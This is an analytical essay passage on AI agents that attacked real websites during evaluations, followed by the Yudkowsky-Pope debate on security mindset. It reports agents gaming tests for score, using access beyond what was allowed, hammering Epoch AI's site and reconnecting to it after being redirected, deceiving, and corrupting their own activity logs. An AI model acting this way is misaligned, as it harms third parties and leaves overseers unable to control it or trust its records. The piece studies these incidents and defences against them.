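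Misconfiguration was clearly part of the cause. Agents couldn't have attacked anyone without a route to the outside, and AISI found that mistakes in some prompts led agents to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. But some agents acted the same way even with the instructions they needed, and different models behaved differently in similar conditions. California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 17 November, blames the company for testing such models without proper oversight, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Even if the complaint is right, poor oversight doesn't explain what the agents did with the access they had.

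The agents' pursuit of their tasks explains more of their behavior. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to find out how the test would score them, and AISI concludes that its agents acted to solve the exercise. Their deception also served that purpose.

andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on BleepingComputer's reporting, describes an October experiment that became public on 16 November. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the real problem set. Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a test address in three hours and more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation logs. When the researchers moved the experiment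 to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server and reconnected to it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

The evidence for hostile aims is much weaker. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks but very little about hiding from people. AISI does not know whether its agent understood that it was dealing with real people or thought the exercise was fictional. Still, the recorded reasoning can't rule out a hidden aim, for the same reason that Marks and colleagues' prompt-only team failed to find one.

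METR also wants independent investigators to examine the training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one question is whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that rewarded it. Until someone answers that, the best-supported explanation of what the agents did is that they were pursuing their task, but this doesn't explain why training produced agents that would go so far. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot".

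### Whether training is an adversary

Researchers disagree about whether computer security is the right model for this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that it is. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* considers a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has only a 1 in 10^2,300 chance of being one of them. A billion random tries a second would never find one, but someone who understands the program can go straight to it.

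Yudkowsky says that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Any process that searches hard for a particular result may reach states that the designers never imagined, whether or not it has hostile intentions. Designers should therefore remove assumptions from their safety argument instead of blocking attacks one by one. In his example, hiding a password file better still assumes that nobody will find it, whereas storing only a one-way scrambled version of each password keeps the passwords safe even if somebody does.

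He applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a system that would hurt people if it became capable enough is the wrong design, even if it seems too weak to do so. He also wants operators to approve each new capability before the system uses it, since a person watching for trouble may react too slowly.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who published a long reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, objects that this treats the training process as an enemy. A burglar who meets a new lock looks for another way in, but gradient descent adjusts weights according to fixed mathematical rules and doesn't invent new obstacles in response to a developer's precautions. Pope also argues that researchers have made great progress in getting models to learn what developers mean, because models trained on a great deal of text are more likely to generalise from a few examples in the intended way. If he's right, security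 intuitions would lead people to expect failures that don't occur.

Pope accepts that a misaligned model would be an adversary and that security thinking would apply to it. The dispute is about how likely training is to produce one. A defender of Yudkowsky's position can reply that training is itself a search for weights that score well, and that many of the weights it could find may score well for the wrong reasons. Developers would then need security thinking to choose the training goal, before any adversary exists. Pope expects far more of the available training goals to lead to acceptable models than Yudkowsky does.

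The Hugging Face attack supports Yudkowsky's point about search. Over a thousand agents looking for a better score found a route that the test's operators had left open through a package cache, and they didn't need to be hostile to the company they attacked. But Pope's objection doesn't cover searches by finished models, as this one was, and the investigators did not study the models' training. The incident also shows a limit to Yudkowsky's advice, because a test of hacking ability has to let the model search for ways to break into something.

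Companies that use agents can limit what an agent can reach before this dispute is settled. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several US banks, none of which had suffered such an incident, were separating their agents from critical systems, restricting their credentials and limiting how long they could work. They were also moving passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach. Moving the records would not have been enough at OpenAI. The agents there had replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, so some entries were already false when the system recorded them.
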